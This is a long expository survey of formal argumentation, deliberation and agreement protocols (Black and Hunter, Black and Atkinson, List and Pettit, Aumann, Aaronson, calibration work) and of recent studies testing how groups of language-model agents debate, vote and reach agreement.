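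Bob still doesn't see how this answers his objection, so he asks what she thought he meant. She thought he was talking about her bills, but he meant the money she has to repay Kate today, so her reply does not defeat his argument.

The system has a move for each part of this exchange. A participant can ask what the other meant by a remark. It can also ask what the other assumed about a remark it made earlier itself, then confirm or correct that assumption. A program keeps a graph of all the moves and works out which of them stand.

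When Bob asks what Alice assumed, his question attacks the link between her reply and his argument. He then corrects her, so the question succeeds and the link no longer counts. His argument stands, and her original argument for eating out is defeated. If she had understood him correctly, he would have confirmed it, his question would have failed, and her reply would have counted as an objection.

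According to Xydis and colleagues, this system is sound and complete if the participants are honest and make every available move. Andreas Xydis's chapter in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Castagna, Mumford and colleagues, 2022) states a broader theorem that covers missing premises, missing conclusions and misunderstandings together. The theorem also requires that participants challenge only each other's incomplete arguments and complete only their own.

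"Sound and complete" has a narrower meaning here than in Black and Hunter's work. The theorem compares the status of each move with the status of the argument its speaker intended, given everything disclosed in the dialogue. It therefore guarantees that leaving steps unstated does not change the outcome based on what was disclosed. It does not compare that outcome with the union benchmark, so the participants may still hold relevant beliefs that never came up.

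The honesty condition is also hard to apply to language models. An honest participant has a complete argument in mind when it speaks, and reveals that same argument when asked. A model might write "But she's pregnant" without having a complete argument in mind. If another participant asks what it meant, it will probably give a fluent answer, but it might have given a different one if the question had been worded differently. The protocol can check that the new argument contains the original fragment, but not whether the model had that argument in mind when it wrote the fragment.

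A designer could instead define the intended argument as whatever the model says it is when asked, and hold the model to that answer from then on. Honesty would then be easier to achieve but less informative, much as soundness is when a designer treats the record as the belief base. This approach would still be useful because the other participants would know exactly which premises they could attack. The speaker would also complete its own argument, so a separate translator would not have to guess what it left out.

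Shaheen and colleagues make similar distinctions in their game for medical experts. A participant can ask for an explanation of something it accepts, a justification of something it disputes, or a clarification of a term it doesn't understand, and each request has its own type of reply. They built the game as a prototype web application, and in a small user study it met medical experts' needs for collaboration. The study suggests that people can work with labelled moves, but it did not test whether the labels and formulas capture what people mean.

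### Leaving only the verdict to a program

In some systems, language models supply all the arguments and a fixed rule only weighs them. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to decide whether a claim is true. A model writes arguments for and against the claim, and may write further arguments for and against those. It then gives each argument a score from 0 to 1 for its initial strength. A formula then determines the answer.

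Suppose the claim starts with a score of *b*, its supporting arguments have a combined strength of *S*, and its attacking arguments have a combined strength of *A*. If *S* is greater than *A*, the claim's final strength is

*b* + (1 − *b*)(*S* − *A*).

Otherwise, it is

*b* − *b*(*A* − *S*).

The system calls the claim true if the result is above 0.5.

One of their examples is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The model gives the supporting argument a strength of 0.85 and the attacking argument 0.70, and the claim ends up at 0.75. These numbers imply a starting score of about 0.71, since 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.15 is about 0.75. Given the model's scores for the claim and the supporting argument, even an objection with the maximum strength of 1 would have led the formula to lower the result only to 0.71 − 0.71 × 0.15, or about 0.60, and the system would still have labelled the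 claim true.

The model's objection in this example begins with a disclaimer about lacking access to precise historical records, which is hardly evidence that the claim is false. The objection counts as an attack because the system prompted the model for an argument against the claim. Labeling attacks this way avoids the need to detect conflicts but does not ensure that the text is a real objection.

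Freedman and colleagues found that their method performed about as well as asking a model directly or asking it to reason step by step, using claims adapted from three existing tests, one of them medical. Its advantage is that a person can see which arguments and scores produced the answer, change them, and predict the direction of the effect. The arguments accurately show how the program calculated the answer, but they don't explain why the model produced those arguments and scores.

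*Rashomon Memory* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) divides the work among several agents. In its demonstration, three agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 advise a company about a client. One covers the client relationship, one covers risk and one covers finance. Each agent stores its own interpretation of events. When someone asks a question, each can propose an answer and attack the others' answers as misleading.

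A program then decides which answers to accept. It starts with those that have no attackers. It then adds any answer whose attackers are all attacked by answers it has already accepted, and repeats this until it can add no more. This procedure gives exactly one result for any set of attacks.

When the agents were asked about the company's current risk exposure, the risk agent attacked both of the other answers, and the finance agent attacked the relationship agent's answer. Nobody attacked the risk agent's answer, so the program accepted it and rejected the other two. Adding or removing a single attack could have changed the result. If the risk agent had not attacked the finance agent's answer, the program would have accepted the answers from both the risk and finance agents. If the relationship agent had also attacked the risk agent's answer, all three answers would have been attacked and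 the program would have accepted none of them.

Sadowski and Chudziak tried only four questions and did not measure accuracy. They describe the reliability of the models' attacks as the central open question. Checking that reliability would be harder in a larger group, because ten agents that each judged every other agent's answer separately would make 90 judgements per question.

### Mathematics as the case where the premise holds

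No translation is necessary if the participants write in a formal language from the start. Mathematicians can do this with a proof checker such as Lean, which tests each step of a proof against fixed rules. Lean applies the same rules whether a person, a language model or a group of models wrote the proof. The check works even if the authors are untruthful or nobody knows what they believe.

Mathematical proof is also not defeasible, so nobody can make an accepted proof invalid by withholding a fact. Thoroughness still matters for finding a proof. If Lean rejects a proof, the proof has a fault or a gap, but the statement may still be true.

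A recent example is the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the advantage quantum computers can have over classical ones. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved it with an AI research system in early November 2026, as The Quantum Insider reported that month in "AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who proposed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote in "Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!" (November 2026) that the proof has a certificate from Lean and that human experts have gone through and understood it. Readers can therefore accept the proof without trusting the system that produced it.

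Lean cannot check whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that *a − b* is at least 0 for all natural numbers *a* and *b*, even though 2 − 3 is −1 in ordinary arithmetic. If the assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion can be proved from them. Someone has to read the statement and the definitions it uses to check that they match the intended claim.

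This is usually much less work than checking the proof, which may be very long, and people can do it once, before the search for a proof begins. A medical inquiry can't all be translated at the start, because every message may add a fact or rule that needs its own translation. Someone could write the five beliefs from the mammogram example in Lean, along with the definitions of attack and defeat, and use it to confirm that the argument for the mammogram is defeated. But Lean could not check whether "hold off on X-rays" should have been translated as *no mammogram*.

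## Deliberation: what can be proved about deciding together

Suppose the surgeon's agent and the patient's agent have settled every fact about the case and must choose between a mammogram and an ultrasound. Both accept that the mammogram would show more and that the ultrasound involves no radiation. The agents prefer different tests because the surgeon's agent puts accuracy first and the patient's agent puts safety first, and further information would not resolve their disagreement.

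The union benchmark for inquiry therefore doesn't work for deliberation. A single reasoner with both agents' beliefs would still need a ranking of accuracy and safety, but each agent has its own. Picking one ranking or averaging the two is a decision about whose values count, and the pooled beliefs don't determine it. Researchers who model deliberation have instead looked for guarantees that any agreed action is acceptable to each participant by its own ranking, and that participants reach agreement whenever an action acceptable to all of them exists.

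### Agreeing for different reasons

*Agreeing what to do* (Black and Atkinson, 2010) describes two agents that share a goal but rank values such as cost and distance differently. An argument in this system consists of an action, the goal, a value, and a statement of whether the action promotes or harms that value. For example, an agent might argue for going to the Italian restaurant because it is cheap.

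Each agent weighs the arguments by its own ranking of values. Arguments for different actions compete, and the one that appeals to the higher-ranked value wins. Arguments for the same action also compete if they appeal to different values. An argument against an action defeats an argument for it unless the agent ranks the value behind the favourable argument higher. An action is agreeable to an agent if at least one argument for it survives.

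An agent agrees to a proposed action if it finds the action agreeable. Otherwise, it argues for an action it finds agreeable. If it has no such argument left, it argues against a proposal it finds disagreeable. If it cannot do that either, it closes. The dialogue succeeds when both agents agree to the same action in consecutive moves, and fails when both close.

In one example, two agents are choosing a restaurant. The first cares most about distance and the second about cost. The second proposes a Chinese restaurant because it is cheap. The first replies that the Italian restaurant is cheap too, which is enough for the second to agree to it. The first agrees because the Italian restaurant is nearby, but it never mentions that reason.

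Black and Atkinson prove that these dialogues always end and that any agreed action is agreeable to both agents. They also prove that the agents will agree if some action is agreeable to both at the end of the dialogue. This result is weaker than the second guarantee, because an agent judges actions by the arguments it knows at the time, and the other agent may have an argument that would change the first agent's judgment.

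In an invented case with the same structure as one of theirs, two agents discuss whether to move a meeting online. The first cares most about health and the second about saving time. Each ranks the other's favourite value last, and both rank people's company above low cost. The second agent says that meeting online would be cheaper. The first objects that people would miss each other's company, and now neither finds the idea agreeable. An agent may argue only for actions it finds agreeable, so both close the dialogue. But each had an unused argument for meeting online that would have persuaded the other. The second agent's was about health, and the first's was about saving time.

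In *Choosing persuasive arguments for action*, Black and Atkinson (2011) therefore let each agent estimate which value will win the other over, and lower the estimate when an appeal to that value fails. They prove that the agents will reach agreement if two conditions hold: some action would be agreeable to both given all their arguments, and at some point one agent finds that action agreeable and knows which value would win the other over.

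However, the agents may agree on a different action. Here is one of Black and Atkinson's examples with invented details, in which two agents choose a venue:

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of values | Access, cost, quiet, privacy | Privacy, cost, quiet, access |
| Argument for a venue | The library is quiet | The hotel is cheap |
| Argument against a venue | The hotel lacks privacy | The hotel lacks step-free access |

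Both agents rank cost above quiet, so they agree on the hotel. Each knows of a flaw in the hotel that it hardly minds but the other would find decisive. Because an agent argues against an action only if it finds the action disagreeable, neither flaw comes up. If both flaws were public, both agents would reject the hotel and accept the library.

The agents in these examples are truthful, but they don't disclose all their arguments. If they did so before choosing, they could compare the actions that each found agreeable, and both failures would disappear. This suggests replacing the union benchmark with the set of actions that every participant would accept, by its own ranking, given everyone's arguments.

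This set may be empty. If each agent has one argument, for a different action, and ranks the value behind its own argument first, the agents will not agree however much they disclose. Black and Atkinson suggest that the agents could then discuss their rankings and offer to change them. In *A dialogical model for collaborative decision making based on compromises*, Zografistou, Flouris and colleagues propose a dialogue in which agents look for the decision that requires the least compromise. In either case, the agents reach agreement by giving up some of what they wanted, which an inquiry does not require.

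### Models that choose a winner separately

Peter McBurney, David Hitchcock and Simon Parsons published an earlier framework, *The Eightfold Way of Deliberation Dialogue*, in 2007. Its eight stages are opening the dialogue, sharing information, proposing options, considering them, revising them, recommending one, confirming it and closing. Kok, Meyer and colleagues write in *A Formal Argumentation Framework for Deliberation Dialogues* that the protocol restricts participants very little and allows a vote to determine the winner. A vote can select an action that some participants reject, and the rules do not ensure that anyone proposes an action that all of them would accept.

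In Kok and colleagues' deliberation dialogues, participants can question a proposal, reject it, or defend it with an argument that explains how it serves the shared goal. As the discussion proceeds, a program marks each proposal "in" or "out" depending on which challenges remain unanswered. Participants can also state which proposals they prefer. The discussion ends when the number of turns skipped in a row is one more than the number of participants, so a discussion among three participants ends after four consecutive skips.

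A separate function then uses these verdicts and preferences to select one proposal or none. A proposal that is "in" has survived criticism, but some participants may still prefer another, so whether everyone can accept the winner depends on the function the designer chooses. Whether the group finds an acceptable action also depends on what participants propose and say.

*Dialogical Two-Agent Decision Making with Assumption-based Argumentation* (Fan, Toni and colleagues, 2014) describes decisions in terms of options, their attributes, and the goals those attributes satisfy. The two agents may have different goals and know about different options. Whether an option satisfies a goal is a factual question, so the agents can pool their knowledge to answer it. An option that satisfies all the goals of both agents is acceptable to both, and truthful, thorough agents who examined every option should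 find it. If no such option exists, the agents still have to decide which goals to give up, and pooling their knowledge does not settle that.

### Settling the facts first

Agents can pool facts but not rankings, so a natural design is to settle the facts in an inquiry nested inside the deliberation. Riley, Atkinson and colleagues built such a system in *An Implemented Dialogue System for Inquiry and Persuasion*. Each agent first opens an inquiry into the facts of the current situation, before the agents argue about what to do.

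In their example, three agents represent a students' union, a lecturers' union and the government, and want to keep education spending on budget. The government's agent reports spending of 13.1, an expected return of 7 and acceptable losses of 3. Spending is over budget because 13.1 is more than the sum of 7 and 3. The lecturers' agent has a rule that overspending leads to cutbacks, so the inquiry also establishes that universities need cutbacks. As in the mammogram case, one agent supplies the facts and another the rule.

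The students' agent then proposes a graduate tax, which the lecturers' agent says is impossible. The government's agent argues that raising tuition fees would promote economic security, but also points out that this would harm equality. The agents share a ranking that puts economic security first and equality last, so the objection fails and the system recommends raising fees.

The benchmark applies again with a shared ranking, because the pooled knowledge and the ranking together determine the recommendation. For this reason, Black and Atkinson classify an earlier version of the system as joint inference, not deliberation. Separating facts from values is still useful in practice, because a user can change the ranking afterwards and see whether the recommendation changes. For example, if equality were ranked first, the objection to raising fees would succeed.

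The system checks facts less rigorously than Black and Hunter's warrant inquiry does. If an inquiry produces arguments for both a fact and its negation, the program accepts the fact and ignores the negation. Riley and colleagues chose this rule to save time, and they recommend that designers replace it with one that suits their application.

The example also shows how much one participant can affect the result. The lecturers' agent asserts that no action can bring spending back on budget. The program ranks such claims above every value, so this one defeats both arguments that an action would meet the goal. The surviving argument for higher fees is based only on economic security, so the system recommends raising fees even though it has no undefeated argument that doing so would meet the agents' goal.

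### The discursive dilemma

Groups often end a discussion by voting, but a vote can leave a group with a decision that contradicts its own reasons. Suppose three language models must decide whether to approve a drug, and all agree that they should approve it if and only if it is both effective and safe:

| | Effective? | Safe? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model 2 | Yes | No | No |
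| Model 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each model's judgments are consistent, but the majority judgments are not. Most models accept that the drug is effective and most accept that it is safe, yet most reject the conclusion that follows. The models therefore approve the drug if they vote on the two premises and a program draws the conclusion, but reject it if they vote on the conclusion itself. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

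Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem is not specific to majority voting. Their theorem concerns a group of two or more individuals who judge a set of connected statements, including at least *P*, *Q*, *P and Q*, and the negations of these. A set of judgments is complete if it accepts each statement or its negation, consistent if it contains no contradiction, and deductively closed if it accepts every listed statement that follows from those it accepts. No rule for combining individual judgments always yields group judgments with all three properties and also meets these conditions:

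- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every combination of individual judgments that are themselves complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- **Anonymity:** the result stays the same if individuals swap their sets of judgments.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a statement depends only on the individuals' judgments on that statement, and the same pattern of individual judgments gives the same result for every statement.

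The drug example proves this for three voters. Exactly two models accept each of the statements "it is effective", "it is safe" and "it is not both effective and safe". Anonymity and systematicity therefore require the group to accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept both that the drug is effective and safe and that it is neither, which is also a contradiction.

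A group of models that votes on connected statements therefore has to give something up. If one model decides, the group gives up anonymity. If the models vote only on premises and a program derives the conclusion, they give up systematicity. Their reasons then support their decision, but they may approve a drug that most of them would reject. If they accept only unanimous judgments, they give up completeness and may leave the question open. Discussion might bring their views close enough to avoid the problem, but it isn't guaranteed to.

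The theorem does not apply to models that vote only on the final answer, because they combine judgments on a single question. But someone who reads the discussion to learn why the group rejected the drug could find that most of the models accepted each reason for approving it. Black and Hunter's inquiry avoids this mismatch because it computes the verdict from the arguments without counting supporters.

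### Voting compared with consensus

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *L-MAD*, compared two ways for groups of language models to settle legal questions. The 264 questions asked whether a statement follows from given articles of Japan's Civil Code. Groups of three copies of a model, each with a different expert persona, either discussed a question until they reached consensus or discussed it for a fixed number of rounds and then voted. Consensus meant unanimity, or a two-thirds majority if time ran out. The comparison below also includes a single model that answered three times and took the majority answer:

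| Model | Single model | Consensus | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.7% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0% | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 73.1% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that consensus suits larger models and voting suits smaller ones, which are more likely to adopt each other's mistakes. Their evidence for this is limited, because they tested only four models and the two methods differ by only two to four points, while some averages varied by about three points between runs. The results show more clearly that discussion helped two of the models and made the weakest one worse.

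In further tests with Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose slightly as the group grew from two to five models, but fell as the discussion went from one round to five. In one case, all three models answered correctly in the first round. In the second round, one model objected that the statement contained an exception missing from the article, and the other two switched to its wrong answer.

Voting also has the advantage of leaving disagreement visible. For mid-tier models, unanimous votes were right about 70% of the time. Split votes, which made up a quarter of the total, were right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. A person could review the split decisions, whereas a protocol that pushes the models to agree would hide many of them.

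### Models that lose their priorities

The legal questions have correct answers, so they test something closer to inquiry than to deliberation. Deliberation also needs participants with priorities of their own. In Black and Atkinson's proofs, each agent's ranking of values stays fixed, no matter how many arguments it hears. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models keep their priorities when discussing how to schedule clinic appointments.

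Three copies of Qwen3.5-4B played an intake worker concerned with timely access, a provider concerned with workload, and a scheduler concerned with efficiency. Each rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and overtime from 1 to 9, then revised its ratings over three rounds. In one version, they exchanged only numbers. In another, they also gave a reason for their ratings and an objection to another participant. For comparison, a formula moved each rating 35% of the way towards the group average in every round.

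The researchers checked whether each role still gave its own main concern more relative weight than the other two roles did. Three roles under four sets of conditions made 12 cases:

| | Clearly more weight | Unclear | Clearly less weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| After exchanging numbers | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| After exchanging arguments | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| After averaging by formula | 12 | 0 | 0 |

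The formula was bound to do well here, because it brings the ratings closer together without changing their order. But the models lost the priorities of their roles, and their changes do not look like compromise. When the clinic faced heavy overtime, the spread of the models' weights roughly doubled during discussion, from 0.022 to 0.045 with numbers and 0.043 with arguments.

The arguments also had little to do with the clinic's situation. In the second and third rounds, 96% of valid responses cited another participant's argument. Yet when waits were unusually long, only 9% of responses listed the average waiting time as information used.

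In a second experiment, models chose between pairs of emergency department plans that traded waiting time against opening hours. Their choices depended largely on which plan came first. Only two of six combinations of model and role showed evidence that the plans' outcomes helped predict the choice once the order was known. A participant whose choice depends on the order of the options does not have the stable ranking that the proofs require. These were small models, and larger ones may be more consistent.

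### One agent for each person

More capable models also have trouble when each represents a different person. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single coordinator that served everyone. The team members could send each other messages. Claude Opus 5 had these results in three of the four settings:

| Setting | Measure of success | Coordinator | Team |
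|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of completed work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing a queue for code changes | Value of accepted changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Patients seeking urgent appointments, with information spread over several calls | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

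Like the single reasoner in the union benchmark, the coordinator receives every request. It also has to weigh the users' interests against one another. The researchers scored the first two settings by fixed values for each task, so the results measure how well the teams met an outside standard, not whether every user would have accepted the outcome.

Missing information explains only part of the gap. In 80% of the cases in the third setting where the Opus 5 team failed to book an urgent patient in time, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. The agents often booked these patients for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Telling the agents to book urgent patients the same day, use information from other callers and finish booking before ending the call raised the team's success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator reached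 84.3% without those instructions.

In the computing setting, many agents never acted, and the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that did fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. Adding a lead agent to the Claude teams improved their results at every team size. With an instruction to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator. Adding a lead gives one participant a special role, which is also one way around List and Pettit's theorem.

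The fourth setting shows what can go wrong when one participant can end a deliberation alone. Agents placed a shared food order or made a group booking, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. Across four models, the request had been sent to the agent that finalised the order in 94–99% of cases, but it had reached that agent's working context in only 47–67%. When the request had reached the agent's context, the final order met it 56–68% of the time, compared with 19–36% when it had not.

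Black and Atkinson's protocol would not allow this, because a decision requires both agents to agree in consecutive moves. Paliskara and colleagues tried a weaker rule, which prevented an agent from finalising the order while it had unread messages. When they reran cases in which Opus 5 teams had failed, the teams succeeded in 73% of them with the new rule and 46% with no changes. Allowing only a lead agent to finalise the order made almost no difference, at 47%.

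## Agreement by exchanging estimates instead of arguments

The guarantees for inquiry and deliberation require participants to state facts, rules or reasons in a form the others can use, and translating prose into that form introduces mistakes. In a line of research that began in economics, participants avoid this translation by telling each other only numbers, such as the probability that a patient has a certain disease. Under some assumptions, these exchanges provably reach agreement quickly. However, the number the participants agree on may be much less informative than what they know together.

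### Why ideal reasoners cannot agree to disagree

In 1976, Robert Aumann proved a theorem about two people who start with the same prior, meaning they assign the same probability to every possible state of the world. They then receive different evidence and update by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities. If their resulting probabilities for some claim are common knowledge, the two probabilities must be equal, even if neither person knows the other's evidence. Common knowledge means that both know the two probabilities, both know that they both know them, and so on.

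To see why, take all the states of the world compatible with what is common knowledge. Alice's probability for the claim is *p* in every one of these states, so the claim's probability over the whole set is *p*. The same reasoning with Bob's probability gives *q*. Both results use the same set and the same prior, so *p* equals *q*.

Announcing the estimates once does not usually make them common knowledge, because each person may change their estimate after hearing the other's. In 1982, John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis described what happens when the two continue. Alice announces her estimate, Bob updates on it and announces his, Alice updates on that, and so on. If the number of possible states is finite, the announcements can rule out states only finitely many times, so the two eventually settle on the same estimate.

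For example, suppose someone tosses two fair coins. Heads is worth two points on the first coin and one point on the second. Alice sees only the first coin, Bob sees only the second, and they want to estimate the fraction of the three possible points that was scored. The first coin lands heads and the second lands tails, so the answer is 2/3. Alice announces 5/6, because she can see two points and expects half a point more. Bob knows she would have announced 1/6 if her coin had landed tails, so he infers that it landed heads and announces 2/3. Alice can now tell that his coin landed tails, and she agrees.

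They have found the exact answer without mentioning either coin. But Alice's first number completely revealed her coin, so exchanging estimates does not always keep the evidence private.

### How long agreement takes

The argument from finitely many states gives no useful limit on the length of the conversation. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Scott Aaronson (2005) found a limit that does not depend on how much the two people know. Suppose they are estimating a quantity between 0 and 1, and want the probability that their estimates differ by more than ε to be at most δ. If they take turns announcing their estimates, they need at most 1/(δε²) messages. Agreeing to within 0.25 with 75% probability takes at most 64 messages, and agreeing to within 0.1 with 95% probability takes at most 2,000.

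The proof tracks the square of the latest estimate, averaged over all the states the prior allows. When Bob hears Alice's estimate, he bases his new one on his own evidence and everything he can infer from hers. This raises the average square by exactly the average squared difference between his new estimate and hers. So as long as the two differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message adds more than δε². The average square cannot exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

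The messages can also be very short. Each speaker only needs to say whether its estimate is "high", "low" or "medium" relative to that of an imaginary listener who has heard the whole conversation but has no private evidence. The number of messages still grows at the same rate, although the constant in Aaronson's proof is 3,072 instead of 1.

A short conversation may still require a lot of computation, as with the propositional inquiries that Parsons and colleagues analysed. Aaronson shows how agents with limited computing power could imitate ideal Bayesians, but this takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). When ε and δ are both 0.25, the exponent is 262,144 before any constant factor.

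The theorem also requires both agents to have the same prior, update on it perfectly and report honestly, and each must know what the other would announce in every possible state. The probability δ is calculated from their shared prior, so if that prior is badly wrong, the theorem does not limit how often they will actually disagree. Agreement may not last either. Aaronson notes that there may be cases where two agents nearly agree for many messages and then disagree sharply at the next one.

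### Agreement without the answer

Two people can also agree without learning anything from each other. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this point, which comes from Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, with an example in which Alice and Bob each see one fair bit, a 0 or a 1, and want to know whether the two bits differ. Whatever Alice sees, the probability that Bob's bit is different is one half, so she announces one half, and Bob does the same. They agree at once, but neither learns anything about the other's bit, because each would have announced one half whichever bit they saw. Repeating the announcements would not help, even though a single reasoner who saw both bits would know the answer.

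This exchange is incomplete by the union benchmark. Both agents were honest and said everything the protocol allowed, but the protocol gave them no way to express the relevant fact. Under Black and Hunter's protocol, an agent with the rule "if the first bit is 1 and the second is 0, they differ" would open an inquiry on it, and the agents would then assert their bits.

The two bits are what economists call complements, because they are informative only together. The fact that the patient is pregnant is similarly related to the rule about pregnancy and mammograms. Each coin, by contrast, improves the estimate whether or not the other is known.

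*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) identifies a condition under which agreement brings accuracy. Two pieces of evidence are substitutes if learning one is less valuable to someone who already knows the other. The theorem requires this to remain true however the conversation narrows down the possibilities. The two bits violate the condition because learning Alice's bit reduces the expected squared error from 1/4 to 0 for someone who knows Bob's, but does not reduce it at all for someone who doesn't.

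If the condition holds, two Bayesians who run Aaronson's protocol with short messages will come within a chosen error ε of the estimate they would make with all their evidence combined. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), this takes on the order of 1/ε³ bits. It also follows that once they are close to agreement, they stay fairly close.

### Calibration in place of perfect rationality

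These results still assume perfect Bayesians with a common prior. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces both assumptions with a condition that a program can enforce. In its setting, a doctor and a predictive model see different information about a new patient each day. They take turns predicting an outcome between 0 and 1 until two consecutive predictions are within ε of each other, and then both learn the outcome.

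The condition, called conversation calibration, requires the average outcome to be *v* across all the days on which, at a given round, the doctor had just predicted *v′* and the model replied with *v*. For example, among the patients for whom the doctor said 30% and the model then said 60%, exactly 60% must have the disease. This must hold for every round and every pair of predictions, and the doctor must meet the same condition.

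If both parties do this, then over a long enough series of days they agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. This matches Aaronson's bound, except that δ is a fraction of days instead of a probability. On the days when they agree within that limit, their final predictions also have a lower squared error than either party's initial predictions, and longer conversations bring larger improvements.

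The researchers extend this result in three ways:

- If the parties predict *d* quantities at once, the limit becomes *d*/(ε²δ) rounds.
- If they name only the action they think best, such as a treatment, the limit is 1/(εδ) rounds, however many quantities the choice depends on. Agreement here means that each considers the other's choice within ε of the best.
- If there are more than two parties, none has to speak more often than before. It is enough for one party to be calibrated with each of the others, and for each of them to be calibrated with it.

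Ideal Bayesians with a correct prior meet the condition automatically, so it is weaker than Aumann's premises. More importantly for language models, a designer can impose it from outside. The paper gives an efficient algorithm that adjusts any predictive model's predictions during the conversation so that they are approximately calibrated, regardless of who the other participant is. No one knows of a similar method for making a model truthful or thorough.

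The algorithm needs feedback on many true outcomes, though. If both parties round their predictions to the nearest tenth, there are 121 pairs of predictions to keep calibrated at every round. A group of models could collect this feedback if it predicts hospital readmissions every day, but not if it investigates a single unusual case.

Calibration does not solve the two-bit problem either. If the bits are fair, they differ on half of all days, so two parties who always estimate one half are perfectly calibrated.

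### When agreement captures the pooled information

*Collaborative Prediction* addresses this gap. Collina and colleagues keep the same daily conversations but compare the final predictions with a version of the union benchmark. They choose a class of joint predictors, or formulas that use both parties' information, and ask whether the final predictions do at least as well as the best formula in that class, chosen in hindsight. For example, the class might contain all linear formulas with a limit on the size of their weights. A linear formula multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results.

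Their theorem has two conditions. The first strengthens conversation calibration by comparing each party's predictions with those of a class of formulas that use only that party's information. Across the days that share a given pair of consecutive predictions, the party's squared error must be no higher than that of the best formula in its class.

The second condition, weak learning, connects the three classes. If any joint formula predicts better than stating the average outcome, at least one party must have a formula of its own that does too. The improvement can be much smaller than the joint formula's, but the condition must hold for every possible distribution of information and outcomes.

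If both conditions hold and the conversation has enough rounds, the squared error of the final predictions is at most that of the best joint formula, plus a term that becomes negligible. The number of rounds needed does not depend on how much data each party has.

Once perfect Bayesians agree, they are at least as accurate as the best linear formula on their combined information, whatever their prior. This guarantee covers the coins, whose points add up. It also holds for the two bits, but there it only guarantees that they do no worse than always predicting one half, because neither bit is correlated with the answer and the best linear formula ignores both. If the class of joint formulas also included "1 if the bits differ, otherwise 0", the weak learning condition would fail, because that formula is always right and neither party alone can do better than predicting one half.

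So this kind of completeness is relative to a class of formulas, and someone has to know that the class suits the problem. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents who exchange their opinions on the best action, and shows that the reward agreement guarantees falls exponentially with the number of bits that a solution to the problem requires. The substitutes and weak learning conditions are favourable because both imply that this number is at most a constant.

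### Whether language models are calibrated

Aumann's premises do not describe language models well. A model that changes its answer when someone rewords the question, as many did in Faghih and colleagues' tests, has no single prior to share. Researchers can also test whether a model updates like a Bayesian, which cannot predict the direction its estimate will move because it has already adjusted for any change it expects. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this property to measure whether models, as they reason, systematically become more confident in whatever they already favoured, regardless of the evidence.

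Calibration is more realistic, but recent models vary widely in how well calibrated they are. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated under ordinary conditions and slightly overconfident when the evidence was buried. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models scored worse than a calibrated random guesser. Two models scored better than the human tester.

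Confidence can be informative without being calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and give a probability for each. The model then attempted the 87 that passed an audit. Its probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714, meaning a randomly chosen success had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

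A program can correct overconfidence by replacing each confidence number a model states with the past success rate for that number. But the correction cannot add distinctions that the model did not make. GPT-5.6-sol stated confidence between 90 and 100 for almost all its answers, so if its success rate hardly varied within that range, the corrected figure would be about 82% almost every time. Those predictions would be calibrated, but a partner would learn very little from them about any particular question.

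None of these three studies tests conversation calibration, which depends on what the other party has just said. A model might be calibrated when it answers alone but not when it defers to a confident partner, as models often do. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) studies conversations between models with complementary private information. It compares four kinds of message: a recommended action, a stated probability, the distribution of a model's answers over repeated responses, and a probability recalibrated for conversation.

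### A model of debate with no expected gain

In the most common form of debate among language models, the participants have no private information. Several copies of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers and answer again. The majority answer wins, with no separate judge. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved in *Debate or Vote* that in a simple mathematical model of this process, the discussion does not raise the expected belief in the right answer.

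In their model, each agent has a weight for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. It picks an answer at random according to these beliefs. After seeing a round of answers, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent that gave that answer, including itself.

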